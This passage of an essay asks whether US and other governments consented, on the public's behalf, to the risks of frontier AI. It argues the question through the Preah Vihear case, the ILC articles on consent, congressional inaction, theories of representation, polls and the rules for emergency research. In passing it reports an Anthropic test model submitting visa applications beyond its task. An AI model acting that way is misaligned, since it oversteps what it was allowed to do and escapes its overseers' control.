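A looser standard would help the developers more. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends the view that people tacitly consent when they do not actively dissent. But he is writing about what makes a government legitimate, and a standard meant for that question may be too loose for judging whether a company may endanger someone. Governments have also dissented from some of what AI companies do. The Federal Trade Commission has issued subpoenas, and the European Commission has demanded explanations for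 the hacking of Hugging Face.

### The temple on the map

Courts have had to decide when a government's silence binds it, and the most famous case supports the developers' side. In 1904 France, which ruled Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that part of their border would follow a watershed. Siam lacked the means to draw the maps and asked French officers to do it. In 1908 the French delivered eleven maps, one of which put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the temple was on the Siamese side of the true watershed.

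The International Court of Justice (1962) held that Siam had accepted the border shown on a map. A joint border commission had never approved the map, so it was not binding at first. But France had sent Siam fifty sets of the maps, and the Siamese interior minister, Prince Damrong, had thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. The court said the circumstances "called for some reaction", and Siam did not react then or for many years. The court quoted a Latin maxim that someone who is silent seems to consent if he should have spoken and could have.

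Thailand's excuses resemble ones that governments might offer about AI. It said that only minor officials had seen the maps. The court found this untrue, and added that a government which shows such a document only to junior staff does so at its own risk. Thailand also said that it had accepted the map by mistake. The court replied that a state cannot rely on an error that it could have avoided or had reason to suspect, and Siam had accepted the maps without checking them. Thailand then missed several chances to object before it first raised the matter in 1958. It believed its own survey in 1934–35 showed that the map was wrong, yet in 1937 it confirmed the existing borders in a treaty with France and produced a map with the temple in Cambodia.

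A developer could make a similar argument about AI. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Reports, as Siam had asked for the maps. They admitted at Bletchley Park that they did not fully understand frontier models, so they had reason to suspect that they were underestimating the danger. They met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi and still did not tell the companies to stop. On this argument, if the experts in a testing centre knew more than the minister, the government was responsible for that gap.

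But the French sent the government whose land was affected a map with an exact line on it, and anyone who looked could see which side the temple was on. No developer has given governments an equally plain statement of the danger it proposes to impose, and the companies still haven't disclosed some of the relevant facts. Courts also have a special reason to hold states to old borders, because neighbours need to know where their land ends. The court would not let a state reopen a border on the grounds that the area had turned out to matter more than anyone had realised, but governments regulating a new technology need to be able to reconsider their decisions for that reason.

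### Consent between states

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has since written down the general rules in its articles on the responsibility of states, which it adopted in 2001 and the United Nations has published with a commentary. The articles govern what one state may do to another, so they do not apply directly to a government's consent to a company's work, but they are the most careful account available of how a government consents.

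Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to an act cannot then complain that the act wronged it. The commentary requires the state to give its consent freely and to express it. It is not enough that the state would have agreed if asked, which rules out one of the ways Simmons says an act can "imply" consent. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate consent. Consent also covers only what the state agreed to. A state that lets another's airliners cross its territory has not agreed to let troop planes through, and a state that accepts foreign soldiers for a fixed period can object if they stay longer. Similarly, an official who agrees to the release of one model has not agreed to the training of its successor.

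A state can consent without saying so. In 1910 the Indian revolutionary Vinayak Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. A tribunal decided the next year that France had implicitly consented through the gendarme's conduct. Because the gendarme acted, the case is a better precedent for the government testers who helped get Fable 5 back on the market than for a government that stands by.

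Article 45 deals with silence after a wrong. A state can lose its claim by waiving it or by acquiescing in its lapse, but a waiver must be unequivocal, and the passage of time alone is not enough. Australia once argued that the leaders of Nauru, a Pacific island, had given up their claim for the repair of land ruined by phosphate mining, through an agreement and remarks made around independence. The International Court of Justice found the remarks too unclear. There is no fixed time limit, although in 1970 the Swiss government suggested 20 to 30 years, compared with the three years governments have had since Bletchley.

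The International Law Commission (2018) addressed silence again in its conclusions on customary law, the unwritten rules that states create by following a practice and accepting it as law. Under conclusion 10, a state's failure to react over time can be evidence that it accepts a practice, if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In its commentary, the Commission says that silence may be especially significant when a state knows of a concrete action that immediately harms its interests. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to this description than a training run whose dangers lie in the future. Statements made casually or in the heat of the moment carry less weight than considered ones, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the president's social media posts as evidence of either consent or objection.

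Some treaties set up panels of independent experts, who publish their views on what the treaty requires. In a second set of conclusions from that year, the International Law Commission (2018) warned against presuming that a government accepts such a view if it says nothing about it. For similar reasons, a government that receives the report by Bengio and his colleagues and makes no comment has not endorsed the dangers described in it.

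### When Congress does nothing

American judges have their own long-running argument about silence, because presidents often claim that Congress has approved something by failing to stop it.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result and wrote separately that inaction by Congress could sometimes enlarge a president's power. This required a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that Congress had long known about and never questioned. Frankfurter contrasted the steel seizure with a 1915 case in which presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years. He counted three seizures comparable to Truman's, all within a six-month period in 1941. In 1947, Congress had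 also considered giving presidents a power of seizure and decided against it, so Frankfurter treated its failure to act as a refusal.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court counted Congress's silence in the president's favour. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing for more than $3 million for its work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant. The court found no statute that specifically allowed the president to suspend such claims. But Congress had passed related laws, presidents had made at least ten settlements of foreign claims since 1952, and Congress had held hearings on the Iranian deal without trying to block it. The court upheld the suspension and stressed that its decision was narrow. In *Medellín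 v. Texas* (2008), the court refused to extend this reasoning to a presidential order to state courts, because there was no comparable practice.

These cases are about whether Congress has let the president take a power, so they apply most directly to the administration's approval of models. That practice is about six months old. Much of it is secret, and members of Congress questioned it almost as soon as it began, so it would very likely not meet Frankfurter's standard.

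The developers' best precedent is probably *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The tax authorities had stopped giving tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools, and members of Congress introduced 13 bills to reverse the policy, none of which passed. The Supreme Court conceded that inaction is not often a useful guide, but thought it was significant here because Congress had plainly understood the issue and had passed a related law in keeping with the policy. If Congress debated a bill to halt the training of frontier models, understood what was at stake and voted it down, a developer could make a similar argument. Congress has not debated and voted on the bills introduced in 2026 in this way.

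The Supreme Court has warned against inferring approval from congressional inaction at least as often as it has relied on that inference. In 1969 it called legislative silence "a poor beacon to follow", and in 1990 it said that the same inaction can support several equally reasonable conclusions. Justice Scalia, dissenting in 1987, called vindication by congressional inaction a "canard". Under the Constitution, Congress makes law by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president, so inaction does not make law. William Eskridge's article *Interpreting Legislative Inaction* (1988) sorts the cases by whether Congress had left a ruling alone, re-enacted a statute that courts had already interpreted, or rejected a proposal to change the law. Even a rejected proposal, which looks like the clearest evidence of approval, is ambiguous because a bill can fail for reasons unrelated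 to its aim.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Forty want no new law on AI. Thirty want the government to license models and would vote against anything weaker. The other thirty want companies to pay for any harm they cause, and they oppose licensing because they think it would favor the biggest firms. A bill for each plan gets 30 votes and fails. An outsider sees a legislature that has twice declined to act, although 60 of its members object to leaving things as they are. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, a bill can fail even when 59 members agree on every detail.

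### Was Bletchley an acceptance or a protest?

A government that wants to preserve its rights against another usually protests, and the Bletchley Declaration can be read as a protest. The signatories said that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, placed a strong responsibility on the companies, and resolved to act "as appropriate". A landlord has not agreed to her tenant's keeping the cylinders if she writes to him that they are dangerous, that he must make them safe, and that she may take further steps.

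It can also be read as acceptance with notice. The signatories described the danger, admitted nobody fully understood it, said they favoured innovation, and then let the companies carry on. If the landlord's letter also said she valued the workshop, and she renewed the lease the next day, the tenant might fairly conclude that she had decided to accept the risk.

Neither reading is clearly right, which is a problem for the developers because they need an unequivocal waiver. A vague document drafted to satisfy 28 countries and the EU cannot provide one. But a protest weakens if nobody follows it up. Thailand, for example, made its own maps placing the temple in Thailand but kept using others that placed it in Cambodia. Britain has done much more than the United States to maintain the warning, through an institute that still studies the most extreme risks. An American president who calls those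 risks "things that won't happen" can hardly claim to be continuing his predecessor's protest.

### Fear of falling behind

Officials often defend their restraint by saying that if they stopped American companies, Chinese ones would take the lead. Perhaps permission given under that pressure is not voluntary, and so is not consent.

The commentary to the United Nations text sets a high standard for this excuse. One state coerces another only by leaving it "no effective choice". Making the alternative harder or more expensive isn't enough, and serious economic pressure can qualify only if it also leaves no effective choice. During the First World War, Romania destroyed an American company's oil facilities as Germany prepared to invade. The United States later claimed that Britain had compelled Romania, its weaker ally, to destroy them, and Britain answered that it had offered only "persuasion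 and good counsel". Both governments accepted that real compulsion would have made Britain responsible.

Simmons discusses Joseph Tussman's view that staying in a country can be a sign of consent even if emigrating would be unpleasant, because an inconvenient alternative is still an alternative. He replies that emigrating may mean losing home, family and friends, which can be a disaster even if no one intends it as a threat. On this view, the harm someone would suffer by objecting can invalidate their consent whoever causes it, so it doesn't matter that the AI companies did not create the rivalry with China.

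How heavy the cost is depends partly on how dangerous the official thinks AI is. Suppose that two rival countries each choose whether to pause or race, and that, leaving aside any danger from AI, the results are worth the following to yours:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns your country one point more than pausing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

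Now suppose that each country that races also endangers everyone, which takes *d* points from every country, including itself. Racing now gains you 1 − *d* points, whatever the rival does. If *d* is 0.5, you still do better by racing. If *d* is 2, you do better by pausing, even against a rival who races, because you would get 1 − 4 = −3 by racing and 0 − 2 = −2 by pausing. An official who says that the rival leaves her no choice is therefore also assuming that her own country's racing adds little to the shared danger. She may be right, but that is a judgement about the risk that she can be asked to defend.

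In this example, her decision to let companies race shows only that she prefers racing to pausing alone. She might still much prefer a joint pause, so a developer cannot cite the decision as evidence that she finds the danger acceptable in itself. Her permission is voluntary but conditional on what the rival does.

In practice, the United States has had more options than this simple choice suggests. Trump put the American lead over China at roughly a year. His administration kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and, by VandeHei's account, turned other models away, without any known disaster for American competitiveness. A permanent halt would do far more harm than an 18-day delay, but officials who can refuse one model are not compelled to accept every model. A state also cannot plead an irresistible force if its own conduct substantially brought the situation about. A government that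 dismisses calls to work with China on safety is therefore in a poor position to claim that the race was imposed on it.

The position of smaller countries is simpler. Most of them have not been frightened into agreeing, because no one needs their agreement.

### The objection that a tolerator keeps

People often consent to things they dislike, so an objection does not rule out consent. The landlord could hate the gas cylinders and still sign a paper allowing them. By signing, she would give up grounds for complaint that she would keep if she only tolerated them.

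How officials react after something goes wrong is therefore useful evidence of whether they consented, though people sometimes complain about things they agreed to. When an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders of the SI Force warned that they would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These officials are acting as though they kept their right to object, and no company is known to have replied that the government had already agreed to the risk.

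### Silence, review and signature

A government's silence alone does not amount to consent, because nobody has asked governments whether they object, and most of them could not have enforced a refusal. For silence to count, a company would have to follow the French mapmakers' example and send the responsible officials a plain account of the model it plans to train and what might go wrong, with a deadline for objecting. The government would also have to be able to stop the work.

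Repeated review without refusal can count as consent. Suppose a company gives the NSA a model, knowing that officials have rejected others, and the 30 days pass without a reply. If both sides understand that no answer means yes, the agency's silence counts as consent, as the board members' silence did. The company can then fairly say that the government agreed to this release in light of the dangers that officials examined. But such an understanding is hard to prove because the process is secret, and a company that isn't sure whether the NSA has finished its tests cannot treat silence as agreement.

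Many individual approvals also do not add up to a general one. Portugal once claimed a right to send troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves because permission had always been granted. The International Court of Justice rejected that part of its claim in 1960, in a case that the International Law Commission cites. Portugal had needed permission every time, so India had always been free to refuse. Similarly, each time a company submits a new model for review, it acknowledges that the government could refuse.

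Signatures are normally the best evidence of consent, but the companies that signed the White House accord were making promises about their own conduct. If the metalworker promises in writing to check his valves and the landlord countersigns, she clearly expects the workshop to stay open, since the promise would otherwise be pointless. In Simmons's terms, her signature implies consent to the workshop. It does not express consent to an explosion, and if the metalworker produced the document in court after a fire, it would be a record of a promise he had failed to keep.

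Even a reading more generous to the companies would leave it unclear what happens to a company that misses one of the deadlines the White House added in December. If the accord is a permission with conditions, a company that has no outside auditor by 31 December may have lost that permission. But the commentary on Article 20 suggests that breaking a minor condition does not end a permission. A visiting army that fails to pay rent for its barracks is in the wrong, but it does not become an army of occupation. A missing auditor could be more like unpaid rent or more like staying after the host has said to leave. That would depend on what the government thought it was agreeing to, which the accord does not make clear.

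## Can officials consent on behalf of the people put at risk?

Suppose the NSA studied a new model, understood its dangers and explicitly told the developer to release it. The agency would clearly have consented, but the people the model might kill would not have consented themselves, just as the families upstairs don't when the landlord signs a paper allowing the gas cylinders. The argument applies to them only if its fifth premise is true, that officials can consent for the public.

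### Agents, guardians and representatives

People sometimes consent for one another. One of the families could hire a lawyer and authorize him to settle matters with the metalworker. If he agrees to the cylinders, the family has agreed to them too. But his authority comes from the family, so they can limit it or dismiss him whenever they like. If they hired him only to negotiate about noise, he cannot accept a risk of explosion for them.

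A guardian decides for someone who can't, such as a small child or a patient in a coma. The patient may never have chosen the guardian, so the law restricts how she decides. Under the substituted judgment standard, the guardian tries to work out what the patient would have wanted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). If nobody can tell, she chooses what is best for the patient. *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?* (Broström and Johansson, 2007) describes substituted judgment as one of several competing principles. A guess about what someone would have said carries less weight than what they actually said.

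An official who claimed to consent for voters as their guardian would be treating competent adults as incapable. Guardianship better suits the more than 70 million children in the United States, who face the same risks as adults but cannot vote. Still, a guardian must act for the child's sake, and so could not accept a danger to the child mainly to benefit a company.

Political representatives are more like the lawyer than the guardian, since voters choose them and can dismiss them. But voters rarely instruct them on particular questions. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of what makes someone a representative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes them.

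On the formalistic view, a representative is someone who gained office by a recognized process and whom the people can punish, usually by voting them out. President Trump won an election, and the Senate confirmed the Commerce Secretary who approved Fable 5, so both qualify. The formalistic view sets no standard for how well they behave in office. On the descriptive view, representatives should resemble the people they represent. American officials do so in one important respect, because a global catastrophe would kill them too. On the symbolic view, people must accept the representative as standing for them, and on the substantive view, the representative must serve their interests.

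On the formalistic view, officials have the power to make AI policy. To consent on behalf of the people put at risk, they would also need the power to waive each person's claim against the developer. English law does not let a planning authority waive a neighbour's right to object to noise, and a risk of death is more serious than noise.

### Risks that governments accept for people

However, governments do accept deadly risks on behalf of their citizens, and few people call this a scandal. In March 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage. Six months later Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, far below the $7 billion estimate. People living near two planned power stations in the Carolinas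 challenged the cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. Congress has renewed the law several times.

Nobody asked every neighbour of a nuclear reactor to agree to it. Similarly, while airline passengers choose to fly, people under the flight path do not choose to have aircraft overhead, and a regulator decides how safe those aircraft must be.

A defender of the fifth premise can add that refusing a technology also imposes risks on people without asking them. If a government halted frontier AI, some patients might die because they lacked a drug that AI would have helped discover.

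Elected officials may also be better placed than voters to weigh these risks. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Pitkin explains that Burke thought a nation's interest was an objective fact, which a wise representative could discover whatever the voters thought. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, rather than a delegate, who follows the voters' wishes. A trustee who has read the NSA's test results could judge a model better than people who have not.

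This is a strong argument, and the nuclear case is its best example because the possible harm was so large. But Congress had a published estimate of the worst case, and it publicly passed its law, which provided money for victims. American officials did none of this for frontier AI in 2026. Voters can also change their minds about nuclear power. After Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf, it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. Just over half the voters said no, and the plant has never operated.

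### Harms that voters cannot answer

The formalistic view depends on accountability as well as authorization. If an official approves an unsafe aircraft and it crashes, voters can remove the government. But if an official accepted a risk of human extinction on the public's behalf and extinction followed, no one would be left to hold her to account.

Voters could also lose this power without anyone dying. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as the median human at any cognitive task. Such a system would probably be good at the tasks of governing. People would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and finally set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this an "absent-minded walk", which could end with elections that decide very little. Voters could then no longer use an election to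 withdraw the consent that an earlier government had given.

John Locke's theory suggests an even stricter limit. In the *Second Treatise* he argued that a legislature has only the powers people give it, and that people cannot give a power they lack. He thought nobody had an arbitrary power to destroy their own life or anyone else's, so voters could not authorize officials to agree to their destruction. But accepting a risk of death is different from agreeing to die. People accept such risks when they drive or have surgery, and they can presumably let a government accept some for them. Locke's argument therefore rules out agreeing to a near-certain catastrophe but may not rule out agreeing to a one-in-a-million chance of one, and no government has said which of these is closer to the risk from frontier AI.

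### What an election authorizes

Lazar and Pascal would disagree if the developer argued that Americans had already consented by electing a president who favoured rapid AI development. They want a "democratic greenlight", in which the public decides whether to build AGI at all before anyone considers the guardrails. When GPT-4 was still OpenAI's most advanced model, they argued that a few people at very few companies were making that choice, and that no board of directors could represent everyone it would affect. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can hold a technology back. They also warn that inviting public comments on AI does not give the public control, because the company still picks the questions.

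Their demand goes well beyond what democracies usually require. No one held a vote on whether to build the internet, for example. But a simple example gives reason to doubt that winning a general election settles a particular issue. Suppose 100 people choose between two parties that disagree on three issues, and each person votes for the party they agree with on at least two. Party A wants to slow AI down and Party B does not.

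| Voters | Prefer on AI | Prefer on taxes | Prefer on health care | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | B | B |
| 20 | B | A | B | B |
| 20 | B | B | A | B |
| 40 | A | A | A | A |

Suppose Party B wins an election by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer Party A on AI and 60 prefer it on each of the other issues. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Party B has the right to govern, but it cannot claim that the voters chose its AI policy.

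AI has also been a minor issue for most voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of the 13 issues they said they cared about. Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had fought hard to keep out of Congress, launched the new organization that commissioned the survey. The organization probably did not want that result, which makes it easier to believe. The same voters agreed across party lines that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future.

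### What Americans told pollsters

Even trustees are not free to ignore the people they represent. Pitkin held that a representative should promote a person's interests in a way that the person "does not object to what is done in his name". She allowed for disagreements, but not serious and persistent conflict.

Polls are the best available evidence of whether there is one. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) collects five national surveys from 2026, four of them from the autumn. Of those four, The Economist and CBS News each ran one with YouGov, Quinnipiac University ran another, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the fourth.

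| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October; 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
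| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

The margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between 77 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 55 percent in the CBS poll. The wording probably explains much of it. Few people will say that a company should continue before anyone can evaluate its product's safety, and the CBS question did not include that condition. It is therefore the better measure of support for a slowdown in itself, and 37 percent of its respondents wanted to keep the current pace.

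Opinion also differed by party in the CBS poll, where 68 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. President Trump could fairly say that most of his party had not asked for a slowdown. But 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so many of them seem uneasy about the pace without wanting companies to slow down.

Two later polls gave similar results. An October study, described by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, found that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question is closer to asking whether they consent than a question about speed is. In December the news site Transformer published its own poll, which found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention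 that result in a single line of *The strongest AI bills yet*, without the sample or the question, so the autumn polls are more useful for judging how firm the support is.

Pollsters did not ask in any of the four autumn questions whether people would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job. The polls therefore do not prove that Americans have refused the catastrophic risk, but they make it hard for an official to claim that Americans have accepted it. The disagreement has also lasted for some time. In January, 59 percent of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

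A trustee can defy the polls and explain why. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this narrative accountability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Trump gave a reason in September, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". It did not persuade most people. Only 31 percent of the adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. On the symbolic view of representation, then, nobody in Washington has a strong claim to speak for Americans about AI.

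Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, reads the midterm election results as a demand from voters for a pause on AI development. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the Republican governor after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data centre construction, and 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. Krueger founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and his reading goes further than the results support, since someone can vote against a data centre because it will raise her electricity bill. The measures do show that officials can put a specific question about AI to voters, but none of them covered what companies should be allowed to train in the data centres.

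### People in other countries

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States. They did not elect the officials who approved Fable 5 and cannot vote them out, so under the formalistic view, those officials have no authority over them.

Mansbridge describes legislators who act for people beyond their own districts as surrogate representatives. An American official might likewise care about people in Lagos and weigh their safety honestly, but they would depend entirely on her goodwill. Foreigners can also restrain a powerful country through boycotts, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but someone who has to resort to these has not consented.

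An international tribunal has ruled on a case in which a government let a company harm people across a border. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no country has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada had to pay for the damage. Its authority to let the smelter operate did not allow it to accept the fumes on behalf of American farmers.

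In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted more general articles on hazardous activities. Under these articles, a government that allows such an activity should assess the risk to other countries, notify the countries likely to be harmed and give the people there relevant information. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm with physical causes, so they might not apply to a model that breaks into a foreign bank. They still provide a reasonable standard, which the United States did not meet in 2026. European officials had only partial information about the weaknesses in encryption, although European banks also rely on encryption.

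Each government could perhaps consent for its own people. But well over a hundred countries never signed even the Bletchley Declaration, and American officials did not ask the other signatories before approving Fable 5.

### Criteria the public cannot see

The people who supposedly consented through the NSA do not know what they consented to. The administration withheld the framework for its reviews, and the agency's decisions are secret too. Suppose a voter thinks officials should block any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Officials might use a much stricter threshold, one a hundred times looser, or no numerical threshold at all. She can't check whether they have stayed within limits she would accept, or withdraw her support from decisions she doesn't know about.

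Yet some of the firms that might one day cite the public's consent have seen the framework's terms. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) quotes the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group called the framework the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and argued that it "doesn't work" if only those companies know what is in it.

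Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions and results secret. A company that knew the questions could train a model to pass the test without making it any safer. An attacker could use published results to choose which model to steal.

These reasons apply to tests and findings much more than to criteria. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details of how guards defend a nuclear plant secret, but it publishes how much danger it is willing to accept. It set a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. Terrorists learn nothing useful from that number, but residents can use it to argue that the commission is too lax.

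AI officials could likewise say which dangers they test for, how much risk is too much, who makes the decision and how many models they have turned away. But they may not have settled these matters themselves. A person familiar with the White House's August briefing for companies told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers.

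Congress could also check the reviews in private, as its intelligence committees check spying. This would be much better than no check, but voters would have to trust the checkers. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, because there "it can be seen and questioned". Her FRONTIER Act is one of three bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed any of these bills after an open debate, its decision on AI would be much more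 like its decision on nuclear power in 1957.

### Patients nobody can ask

American medical regulators have already decided when officials can let researchers put people at risk without their consent. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash, and a doctor wants to test a drug that will work only if she gets it within the hour. She cannot consent, and her family may not arrive in time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows the study if it meets strict conditions.

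An institutional review board, the committee that approves a hospital's research, has to find that every condition holds, and a doctor who is not taking part in the study has to agree. The FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors* explains that the sponsor also needs written authorization from regulators beforehand. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls the rule a "narrow exception" to the requirement for informed consent, so officials who approve the study are excusing the lack of the woman's consent rather than consenting for her.

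| Condition for emergency research | US reviews of frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The patients' lives are already in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Most people at risk face no emergency that a new model would end |
| Researchers cannot get consent in time | Officials could put the question to Congress or to voters |
| The study may directly benefit the patients themselves | Many people at risk may gain little or nothing |
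| Researchers consult representatives of the community and publish the plan, risks and expected benefits beforehand | The White House consulted companies and withheld the framework |
| Researchers publish the results afterwards | The NSA has published no results |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| A family member can object if there is time, and the patient can leave the study without penalty | Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe |

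Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for its researchers, reads the rule differently, saying that in essence "the community 'consents'". The manual rightly puts "consents" in quotation marks, because the rule requires researchers to consult the community but doesn't give it a vote. So this reading doesn't show that a public consultation could turn official approval of AI into something close to consent. A few people have been able to refuse in advance. In the mid-2000s, when researchers tested the blood substitute PolyHeme on injured patients in ambulances, residents could wear a bracelet to decline taking part.

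AI policy is not a medical experiment, and the rule does not apply to AI companies. A president also has an authority that no hospital committee has, because the public elected him, so elected officials may well need less consultation than a hospital does. But the regulators who wrote the rule had to let some people face danger without agreeing to it, for the sake of patients who might otherwise die, and they still required researchers to tell the public what they were doing.

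### What a developer gains without consent

Permission from officials may be worth a good deal to a developer even if it does not count as the public's consent.

Officials' consent can make a release legal, as it did for Fable 5 when Commerce lifted the export controls. But people harmed by the model may still be able to sue, and it is still a federal crime for the company to knowingly lie to an agency about something material, even in voluntary dealings. Silence is harder to punish, because withholding information is usually illegal only if another rule requires the company to disclose it. In a voluntary review, a company may therefore have only a moral duty to disclose a bad test result.

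A permission may also have political legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to respect the decision even if they think it is wrong. A law that Congress passed after an open debate would have much more legitimacy than a secret review. Opponents of such a law should try to change it instead of, say, sabotaging a data centre, and the developer could reasonably say it was following a policy that the public's representatives had chosen. In return, the developer must not corrupt the process that gives the policy its authority. Companies may lobby and spend money on elections, as the AI industry did against Bores. But if they hide dangers from voters while campaigning for lighter rules, they cannot rely on the legitimacy of the result.

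Officials who examine a model and approve it also share the blame for a disaster they could have foreseen, but this does not reduce the developer's share. If a landlord and her tenant both ignore a gas valve they know is leaking, each may be fully to blame for the fire. The developer still has to monitor the model, fix what goes wrong and compensate the people it harms. It also has to keep the officials informed, since they cannot act on a fault they have not heard about.

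Permission can provide a partial defence. A developer that showed regulators a specific danger and received a clear approval has a good answer to the charge that it was reckless about that danger. New Jersey law gives drug companies a similar defence. Patients injured by an FDA-approved drug can still sue for compensation, but they usually cannot win punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. A company loses this protection if it knowingly withheld or misrepresented relevant information that it was required to give the agency. An AI developer could fairly ask for similar protection, but it would have to accept that exception too.

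The developer's duty to disclose therefore remains in every case, and telling officials may not be enough to meet it. Although an official can decide that a model is safe enough to release, she cannot decide for a hospital that it would rather not know its patient records are vulnerable. If the details would help an attacker, the developer may have good reason to first tell the government and the people who can fix the problem. The developer should also tell the hospital once the problem is fixed, or once withholding the information becomes more dangerous than disclosing it.
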